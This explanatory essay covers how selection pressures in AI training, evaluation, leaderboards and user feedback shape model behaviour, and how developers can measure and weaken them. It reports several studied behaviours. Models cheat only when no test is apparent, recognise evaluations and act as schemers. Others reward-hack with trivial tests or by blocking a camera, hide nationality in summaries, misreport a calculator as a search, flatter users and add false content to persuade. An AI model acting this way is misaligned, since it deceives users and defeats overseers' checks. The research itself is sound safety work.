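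In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on its choice in the round before.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

Whatever the agent did last round, defecting earns it 0.5 more now and lowers its reward in the next round by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Krueger and colleagues used a learning algorithm that counts only the present reward, so the agent should learn to defect. They wanted it to defect, because an agent that ignores the future has no reason to manipulate its future inputs. With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected.

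The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many agents train side by side. After a fixed number of rounds, known as the interval, the outer loop compares the agents' latest rewards and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. It also randomly changes training settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating, although the rewards and the inner algorithm had not changed.

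To see why, suppose an agent cooperates with probability p in every round. Its average reward is

p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

The first term is the benefit of having cooperated last round, and the second is the penalty for cooperating now. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. Training within each agent lowers p, because it credits an action only with the reward that immediately follows. The outer loop compares whole agents and copies those that score higher. Agents that cooperate now usually cooperated in the previous round too, so they score higher and get copied. Cooperation spreads if the outer loop raises p faster than training lowers it.

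The effect needed a large enough population and a short enough interval. Among 1,000 agents, some will probably cooperate unusually often by chance, which is less likely among ten. A short interval gives the outer loop more opportunities to copy them. A simple algorithm that keeps an average reward for each action also learned to cooperate without an outer loop in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a starting point the researchers had chosen to make this possible.

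Another test replaced the game with a prediction task. The system predicts two numbers that are both zero on average, so its best guess for each is zero. If it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, its average error on that number increases, but the other number becomes easier to predict next time. Systems with ordinary training kept guessing close to zero, whereas large populations that copied their best performers often guessed above 0.5 for that number.

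Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping. Each agent moves to a different copy of the game every round, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever agent arrives next, which may be a defector. This removes the cooperators' advantage, and cooperation fell almost to its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten agents with an interval of one round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

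Context swapping failed in a more complicated test, a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers become more interested in whatever kind of article appears at the top of the page, and they return more often if that article appeals to them. The recommender is trained only to predict the next click. When the most accurate of 20 recommenders were copied every ten steps, accuracy improved faster than under ordinary training. The mix of readers also changed faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. The researchers think this is because the recommenders' audiences grow apart, so the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for the next.

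These are toy settings. Krueger and colleagues programmed their simulated news site so that articles influence readers, and they call the simulation an "extremely crude representation of reality". Their results also required the mix of readers to change faster than individual tastes. The population caused larger changes than ordinary training only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. We can't tell from these experiments how often real recommenders behave like this.

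These results show that a reward and a training algorithm may not determine behaviour if a separate process, the outer loop, decides which learners survive. In the game, adding the outer loop reverses what the agents do, which comes close to showing that selection matters more than the objective in the strongest sense. But agents that cooperate also earn more reward per round, so the outer loop overrode the objective only if the objective was to maximise present reward alone, as the researchers intended.

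### What developers keep

A company that trains several candidate models, tests them and builds on the best runs an outer loop by hand. It compares far fewer candidates than a population of 1,000, and each round takes weeks, which should weaken the effect. But its staff can choose between models using information that never enters the reward.

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, published in December 2025, covers release decisions as well as training. They argue that a pattern of computation can gain influence by pursuing anything correlated with being kept, as long as the way it does so also affects something that causes it to be kept.

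A company might train a coding model on a reward that combines the number of tests its code passes with a score from a reward model, and record that reward in a log file. A pattern that aims at a high number in the log gains influence if it passes more tests, because this raises the reward used in training, but not if it edits the log file directly. The reward sometimes selects against what the developers intended, because a pattern that aims only to write correct code can lose influence to one that also satisfies faulty tests.

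If reward alone determined which patterns survive, those that aim at reward would be among the most successful. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with their graders, which is consistent with this. But developers can also test a model by offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks reward will accept, and the developers can then retrain or withhold it.

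Evaluations are meant to filter out unwanted behaviours, but they also affect which of those behaviours remain. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate versions of a model, of which 900 work honestly, 90 cheat openly and 10 cheat only when nothing suggests a test. All the honest versions pass each evaluation, along with 10% of the open cheats and 90% of the cautious ones.

| | Honest | Open cheats | Cautious cheats | Cheats among all versions | Cautious ones among cheats |
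|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 900 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| After one evaluation | 900 | 9 | 9 | 2% | 50% |
| After two evaluations | 900 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 1% | 90% |

Testing greatly reduces cheating. But the second evaluation removes far fewer cheats than the first, and most of the remaining cheats are the kind it rarely detects.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe several kinds of motivation that could do well under the same selection, so a model that cheats cautiously isn't necessarily plotting anything. It might seek reward or deployment for its own sake. It might be what they call a schemer, a model with a long-term goal that deployment would serve. Or it might have a collection of narrow habits, each suited to one kind of training task. Models with these different motivations could look alike in tests but behave very differently elsewhere.

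Their model is a way of reasoning about selection and doesn't measure how strong each pressure is. They don't expect real AI systems to be perfectly adapted to selection, partly because a system may never try some behaviours that would succeed. The approach would also work poorly if early accidents in training largely determine what a system can learn later. For example, a system penalised a few times for a crude hack may never discover a subtler version that would earn more reward.

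Repeatedly adjusting a model against the same test also makes the test less informative. A score reflects the quality that developers care about, together with luck and anything the test measures wrongly. If quality and error vary independently and follow bell curves, the expected share of a high scorer's lead that reflects real quality is

variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

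When the variance in candidates' quality is nine times the variance in test error, on average 90% of the top scorer's lead reflects better quality. After developers have fixed the problems the test reveals, the remaining candidates will be more alike in quality. If the variance in quality is then only a quarter of the variance in error, just 20% of the lead reflects better quality, so choosing the top scorer on the same test mostly rewards error.

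Developers can make this worse by training on examples that closely resemble the test. The model may then learn to behave well in situations that look like evaluations, or become better at recognising them. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Choosing by leaderboard

Some tests influence choices at many companies at once. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the comparisons between them.

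Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard.

Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, one scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena's *Our Response* notes that the margins of error overlap and says that any lucky advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, enough to turn a 50% win rate into 51.6%. Singh and colleagues had simulated gains of up to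 about 100 points, but Arena replied that this figure depends on how much the simulation assumed the versions differ. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says that, as of April 2026, companies may still test several private versions, but a score remains preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release.

New votes solve the problem of luck, but a company can still select for whatever voters like. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Some of this gap may be luck, since the margins of error overlap too. If the rest is real, a company that releases the higher-scoring version also releases the traits that won it more votes, whether those are accuracy, a friendly tone or longer answers. Later voters probably have similar tastes, so the advantage will last. Arena argues that any sizeable gain has to come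 from substantial improvements to the model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is true to the extent that votes reflect what people need.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how much a model's success at winning votes can differ from its general ability. They gave three copies of a model the same amount of fine-tuning but varied the share of the data that came from Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts on which another AI model judges the answers, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

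| Share of Arena data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on ArenaHard without improving its knowledge score. Arena objects that ArenaHard has no human voters and isn't the live leaderboard. ArenaHard's results correlate closely with the leaderboard's, but a model trained on Arena data might fit ArenaHard better than it fits live voters.

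A high rank can also help a company keep its place. Arena deliberately shows leading models more often, and companies that run their own models receive the prompts visitors send to those models. On some days in early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat them. In January, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

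Choosing among models affects users only if the company releases the winning version or reuses the method that produced it. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said Meta's team had used different Llama 4 models for different benchmarks. A version used only for a benchmark can improve the company's reputation without changing how the model people use behaves.

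### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Customers and audiences also choose between AI systems' outputs, and companies can train on those choices. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how such training affects honesty. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the message the majority preferred. In a second version, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

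The table gives the results for the second version. False content means misrepresenting a product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two. Another AI model, GPT-4o, checked for false content by comparing each message with its source.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
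| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. One sales pitch invented a silicone case for a watch, and one post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. Populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased slightly in both models. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. For example, El and Zou report that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, which is the increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. For sales and elections, their abstract combines the gain from one training run with the harm from another, so the table is a better guide to how much harm accompanied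 a given gain.

Success and dishonesty did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly more successful, while Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation. Training may have reinforced whatever features the winning messages had, which only sometimes included false details. Repeating the training on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change comes from the audience's choices and how much from fine-tuning.

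The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This is very close to the result with the simulated audience. It supports using simulated customers to predict which pitches people like, but it doesn't show that people were responding to false claims.

### How users brought GPT-4o back

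Users can also pressure a company to keep a particular model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After many users protested, Sam Altman promised on Reddit to bring the model back for paying users and said the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Within a week, GPT-4o was available again to all paying users.

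The complaints also affected other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI made GPT-5 less formal and had it use phrases such as "good question" more often, and that internal tests showed no increase in flattery. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from users who preferred the model's warmth and conversational style had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By the time OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after first removing it, the company had tried to give the model's successors some of the traits that people missed.

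This meets the conditions for selection. Models differed in warmth, people became attached to a warm one, and their attachment helped both the model and the trait to survive. Staff read the complaints and decided what to build, so this could happen without anyone turning ratings into a reward. Complaints come mostly from people who care a great deal, so the pressure came from a different group of users than the one that dominates an A/B test, where everyone's mild preferences count towards the average.

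Warmth was one of several reasons for the protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and found signs of emotional attachment or companionship in 27%. Other users had built their work around the model, or objected to losing the choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied 61,846 posts and found that people were concerned about how OpenAI managed its models as well as about their own experience of GPT-4o. Posts with this hashtag come mainly from people who care about the issue, so they can't show what most users wanted.

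Usage figures are also a poor measure of preference, though they give a different impression, because a company that removes a model for low use has often helped to determine that use. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. By then it was no longer the default, and Willison reports that only paying users had regained access to it. Since September 2025, ChatGPT had also been able to switch to another model during sensitive conversations, whichever model the user had picked.

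Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who opposed keeping GPT-4o, calling it "insufficiently aligned" and hoping that it would die soon. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model because it flattered users too much. Users' attachment therefore kept a model available for longer even though at least one insider considered it unsafe, although the version that returned was not the April update.

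### Does competition favour selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, extends the argument about selection to the whole market in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and produces altruism only under special conditions that AI development lacks. He also argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise control which AI systems survive.

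*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" broadly, for traits that expand the influence of AI at people's expense, whether or not the system intends this. An AI system that puts many people out of work counts as selfish, and so does one that helps to develop more capable systems that people understand less well. Competition almost certainly favours some AI that is selfish in this sense, since companies buy software that reduces their labour costs. The more alarming claim, that competition favours systems with a drive to preserve themselves or dominate others, is much less certain.

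The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI systems can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but compare their development to the domestication of animals. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents plan and direct more of it. AI developers choose traits that they and their customers want, much as farmers breed animals for obedience and docility. Even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish systems, because a system that disobeys its users is a bad product. But in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls natural selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as much as in nature.

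The comparison with domestication is most convincing for traits that the people choosing can see and have reason to care about. A business will stop using an agent that deletes its files, and the developer will try to fix the problem. Domestication gives less protection against traits that come along with the desired ones. Breeders who chose bulldogs for their flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. In El and Zou's experiment, audiences chose the messages they liked but could not check them against the source, and most of the trained models became less truthful.

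Buyers also have little reason to reject a trait that harms only other people. The law can change this by penalising sellers who deceive customers. US law, for example, prohibits deceptive sales practices. The law's effect on selection depends on how often regulators discover the deception. If misleading pitches raise a company's annual profit by 6% and the chance of getting caught is 2% a year, the penalty has to exceed three years' profit (0.06 ÷ 0.02) before honesty is more profitable. With a 20% chance, about four months' profit is enough.

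Domestication also depends on people continuing to do the choosing. Hendrycks describes a feedback loop in which selfish systems take control away from people, and that loss of control helps more selfish systems spread. He acknowledges that international coordination to limit competition could break this loop. The two sides therefore disagree less about how selection works than about whether developers and governments will keep enough control over it while they compete.

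## Can these effects be predicted and measured?

Developers can control selection only if they know what it favours. To learn that, they can look for feedback loops before release, estimate how strong a loop is, or detect its effects afterwards. These tasks need different methods, and a company can succeed at one and fail at another. OpenAI, for example, noticed its models' use of creature words months before it found the reward that had encouraged it.

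### Finding a loop before release

A causal influence diagram uses arrows to show how a system's decision affects other things and, through them, the score the system tries to maximise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recommender that chooses posts and earns a reward for clicks. One arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, because people click on posts that interest them. Another runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and a third from those opinions to the clicks.

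Everitt and colleagues prove that a system can have an incentive to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from the decision to the score. The user's opinions lie on such a path, so the recommender might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict. The developer could remove the path by rewarding the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions would not raise the score. This works only if the separate model predicts what the user would have clicked on without the influence of earlier posts.

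A path in the diagram shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. A missing arrow is a more serious problem, because it can make a risky system look safe. In the game that Krueger and colleagues studied, agents had a reason to cooperate because an outer loop copied those with the highest scores. A developer who overlooked that loop might draw only one agent and its present reward, and the diagram would then show no reason to cooperate.

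The method is also designed to exclude side effects. A recommender may change people's opinions even though doing so does not improve its performance, and later training on their clicks can perpetuate the change.

By trying a new model on realistic inputs, developers can find some behaviours that nobody thought to put in a diagram. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next answer. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders estimate how common the known kinds will be.

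The method was tested on about 1.3 million conversations from the GPT-5 series. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation had predicted the direction 84% of the time. Where the two could be compared, the simulation was right 92% of the time and OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. The method would also have caught "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. In this behaviour, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

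Forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur were less reliable. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product, which OpenAI can partly fix. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, though, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

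The simulation also leaves out feedback, because users wrote the messages in response to an earlier model. It can't show how people will adapt to the new model, or what a later version will learn from their reactions. This could matter a lot, because the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive deployments. However, OpenAI also changed system prompts during those deployments, so users may not have caused the variation.

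### Estimating a loop's strength from successive models

If a developer already knows about a loop, three successive predictions may be enough to measure it. Hardt shows how to do this for the retraining model in which each new prediction combines a fixed, model-independent part with β times the previous prediction. Suppose a platform predicts a video's average watch time as 1.00 minute, then 1.50 after one retraining and 1.75 after another. The fixed part is the same each time, so it cancels out when the developer compares the changes. Each change is β times the one before:

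β = (1.75 − 1.50) ÷ (1.50 − 1.00) = 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 0.5

The model-independent part is what remains of a prediction after subtracting the feedback:

1.50 − 0.5 × 1.00 = 1.0

The stable point is therefore

1.0 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2.0

The developer learns where retraining will end before it gets there. If training includes a penalty δ on large predictions, β is (1 + δ) times the ratio of the changes.

The calculation also works for each item separately. In the earlier example of two equally good videos, the first three predictions would be 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35 for video A, and 0.20, 0.38 and 0.542 for video B. These give feedback strengths of 0.5 and 0.9, so the developer could foresee the fivefold gap when video B's prediction was only about 1.5 times video A's.

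The estimate fails if the environment changes between rounds, because the formula attributes the effect of that change to feedback. Suppose the video in the first example becomes slightly more popular for some outside reason, so that its model-independent part rises from 1.0 to 1.1 before the last retraining. The third prediction is then 1.85 instead of 1.75. The formula gives a β of 0.7 and a stable point of about 2.67, while the true values are 0.5 and 2.2.

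Hardt's result also assumes unlimited data in every round. With limited data, the estimate gets worse as retraining converges, because the changes between predictions shrink while the random error in each prediction doesn't.

### Keeping some users outside the loop

A company can separate the effects of a loop from those of outside events with a randomised holdout. It keeps a random group of users, or a random part of its data, outside the loop and compares it with the rest. Outside events affect both groups, so they don't explain a difference between them. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests every day and keep a holdout group that receives none of the changes. This lets them measure the combined effect of the changes over a long period. Such a holdout could reveal a problem like the one with OpenAI's April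 2025 update, whose parts had each looked beneficial when tested separately.

If the feedback loop operates through training, the holdout group needs its own model. If a company leaves some users' ratings out of the training data but gives those users the same chatbot as everyone else, both groups see the same behaviour, so comparing them can't show how the ratings changed the model. The company would have to train a second version without any ratings and keep it up to date in every other way.

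Shared data can bias an A/B test even when the groups use different algorithms. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied a test in which a large recommender promoted recently published content in some countries. People in the other countries also engaged more with new content, especially where their tastes overlapped with those of people in the test countries, probably because both algorithms learned from the same pool of data. The control group was therefore partly exposed to the feedback loop, so the test would understate the loop's effect.

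A company can prevent this by training each algorithm only on its own users' data. But each algorithm then has less data, which may harm one more than the other. Assigning whole groups of similar users, such as everyone in a country, to the same algorithm avoids that problem but makes the results less precise.

Many A/B tests are also too short. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, measured how Google's users gradually learn to ignore adverts or pay more attention to them. The studies usually ran for about three months, and users' willingness to click approached its new level along a roughly exponential curve. Suppose that after t days, the share of the final change that has happened is

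1 − *e*^(−t/60)

A two-week test would then capture 21% of the final change, and a three-month test 78%.

Even a long test mixes what users have learned with the immediate effect of seeing different adverts, which varies with the season and with other updates. To separate the two, Google showed both groups the same adverts at the end of the test, so any remaining difference in clicks came from what the groups had experienced earlier. To track learning during the test, Google also compared the long-term group with a different random set of people each day, who saw the same adverts that day but had not had time to learn from them.

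The studies led Google to cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. A company could use the same design for a chatbot. It would give two groups of users different versions for several months, then give both groups the same version and check whether they still rated it or relied on it differently.

Such a test should count the people who leave as well as those who stay. Simionato (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, points out that a change can look good at first and neutral later, yet still reduce a service's total value by driving users away.

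Running every test for longer would not solve these problems. According to *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, companies end most long-term holdouts without learning anything from them. It recommends a holdout mainly when developers have strong reason to expect users' responses to change over time. A developer therefore needs some idea of the loop before deciding to measure it.

### Telling a real change from noise

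Without a holdout, developers and outside researchers can compare two versions of a model by asking both the same questions. But a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a difference may be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) presents a test that measures both this variation and any change in a model's dispositions, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests.

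The main experiments use 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about oversight, each in six wordings. The questions cover, for example, whether the model would turn down access it doesn't need, or accept being shut down. Another 35 prompts are harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate AI model classifies each answer as aligned or not.

To check whether the test could detect changes of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all across versions. Kaplan compared each version with one trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

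Every version answered every question twice, and any difference between its two sets of answers is noise. On self-interest, this difference was statistically significant for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning switched on, and roughly 6 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. A better judge would help much less, because most of the noise came from the tested models.

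An overall score can hide a large change in one tendency. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven tendencies in a version of Qwen trained entirely on harmful answers. The overall share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the share on self-interest questions fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new self-interest questions to check this and found a smaller but still clear drop of 12 points.

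Reasoning can also hide a change. Qwen gave aligned answers about self-interest less often than the version trained on correct advice, and the table shows by how much.

| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning (points) | Change without reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

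In a further experiment at 75%, allowing the model just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop from 21 points to 5. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model wasn't hiding bad intentions behind good behaviour. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, because they contained none, and that reasoning may also restore the effect of its original safety training. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a model that passes tests with reasoning could behave differently in a product.

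Kaplan caused these changes deliberately in two small models, and the questions look like tests, so the experiments don't show how well the method would detect a slow change in a commercial model. Detecting such a change early would probably take a very large number of answers. In the earlier example of a trait whose odds grow by 5% a round, the first round raises the trait's share of answers from 1% to 1.05%. Confirming that rise by the same 80% standard takes about 640,000 independent answers from each version. After 47 rounds, when the share is about 9%, about 110 answers from each version are enough.

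Commercial models do change while keeping the same name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage was about a fifth smaller. The other models' successors also favoured these founders, but by different amounts. The direction of this bias was therefore more predictable than its size.

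The settings matter in commercial models too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing two dilemmas about vets between one round of data collection and another. The model refused none of 480 such questions with one reasoning setting and nearly all of them with two others. A comparison over time is therefore useful only if researchers record the settings as well as the model's name. Even then, it shows only that behaviour changed, not which loop, if any, caused the change.

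### What developers can forecast

Developers can often forecast the direction of a change if they know how common a trait is, how much it raises an answer's chance of being kept, and how quickly the loop runs. At Meta, anyone who had counted how often messages containing "bye" received a heart could have predicted that training for hearts would produce more goodbyes. Reflection AI's equation turns such measurements into forecasts, and Trait Selection Decomposition extends the approach to traits that spread between tasks. These forecasts are less reliable over many rounds.

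Predicting which accidental trait a model will pick up is much harder. Suppose a developer tests 10,000 words and phrases to see whether answers that contain them earn higher rewards, using the usual 5% significance threshold. About 500 would pass by chance even if the reward favoured none of them. A stricter threshold would shorten the list, but the list would still include many words that do accompany good answers and that nobody would mind seeing more often. OpenAI could confirm that its reward favoured "goblin" once it knew which word to check.

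Studying the reward reveals even less about traits that it doesn't favour at all, since chance can settle those differently in each training run.

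## How can unwanted pressures be removed or weakened?

Developers can't predict every trait that a loop will favour, so the most useful remedies also work on traits that nobody has identified. Some remove the incentive behind a behaviour. Others weaken the loop, stop traits from passing to the next model or limit the damage after a release. Most of them reduce performance or speed.

### Ignoring reward gained by changing people

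A recommender rewarded for clicks can get more reward by changing what its users want. The developer could try to write a better reward, but would then have to decide which tastes or political opinions the software should encourage. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a training method that avoids that decision. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation, as people's preferences are. Their agent still maximises reward, but its training ignores any reward it gets by changing the delicate part.

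To calculate this, the developer scores each action as if the delicate part had developed in some default way. The default can come from simulating a policy the developer trusts, from a rule about how people's tastes usually change, or from assuming their tastes stay the same.

In a small example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1, and the short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With the person's position frozen, training scores every plan as if the person were still in the way, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate part, here the person's position, but has no reason to cause them.

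Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tried the method on the simulated news site where context swapping had failed. They changed the outer loop to score each recommender on how accurate it would have been if users' tastes had followed the default. Tastes then changed less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer.

Tastes still changed, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they are shown. Even random recommendations had some effect. The method removes the incentive to change people but not the side effects of serving them, so it is safe only where those side effects are unlikely to do harm. It also relies on a good estimate of how people would have changed anyway, and experiments can't fully provide one when the effects take several steps. The preference-shift penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested needs a similar estimate.

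### Rewarding one step at a time

Some reward hacks need several steps that pay off only together. An agent might write easy tests for its own code, for example, and then write poor code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits the early step with the later reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, which trains each action only on

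immediate reward + approval

An overseer gives the approval by judging how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing its results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

Suppose a thorough set of tests and an easy set both score 0.9 for correctness, but the agent's code would later pass 60% of the thorough set and all of the easy set. Ordinary training gives the easy set 0.4 more reward than the thorough set. MONA gives both sets a reward of 0.9, so the easy set has no advantage.

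Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- **Programming.** Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then code. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA its measured reward was lower and its code was better.
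- **Loan decisions.** The same model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.
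- **A grid puzzle.** An agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees this happen. Ordinary training led the agent to block the camera and push in a second box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the published data that it did so in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and in none after MONA, when it did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

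The overseer's approval must not depend on results. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each application, and the quality of the copy's decision served as the approval. The hack came back because the frozen copy also picked up the hints about nationality.

Real overseers are less reliable than the near-perfect one in the puzzle. Heath replaced that overseer with a model that had learned from examples which actions to approve. The best version never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so short training may explain much of the low success rate.

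MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think developers can still find and fix most hacks. MONA does nothing about single-step hacks, such as a flattering answer that earns a thumbs-up, so it would not have prevented GPT-4o's sycophancy.

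An outer loop could undo some of the benefit. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, agents trained only on present reward learned to act for future reward once an outer loop copied the highest scorers. Similarly, if a company trained some candidate models with MONA and others without it, then released the one with the highest measured reward, it would tend to choose a model that hacks its reward.

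### Weakening the loop

A penalty for moving away from a reference model stabilises retraining by adding curvature to the loss, but it measures distance and not harm. The usual penalty for changing a behaviour's probability from p to q is

q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

If a harmless greeting goes from 1% to 50% of a model's answers, the KL divergence from the old distribution of answers is about 1.61. If dangerous advice goes from 0.1% to 1%, the divergence is about 0.014. A KL penalty is therefore about 115 times as large for the greeting as for the dangerous advice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that the right strength for such a penalty is hard to judge, especially if nobody can detect the hack it is meant to prevent.

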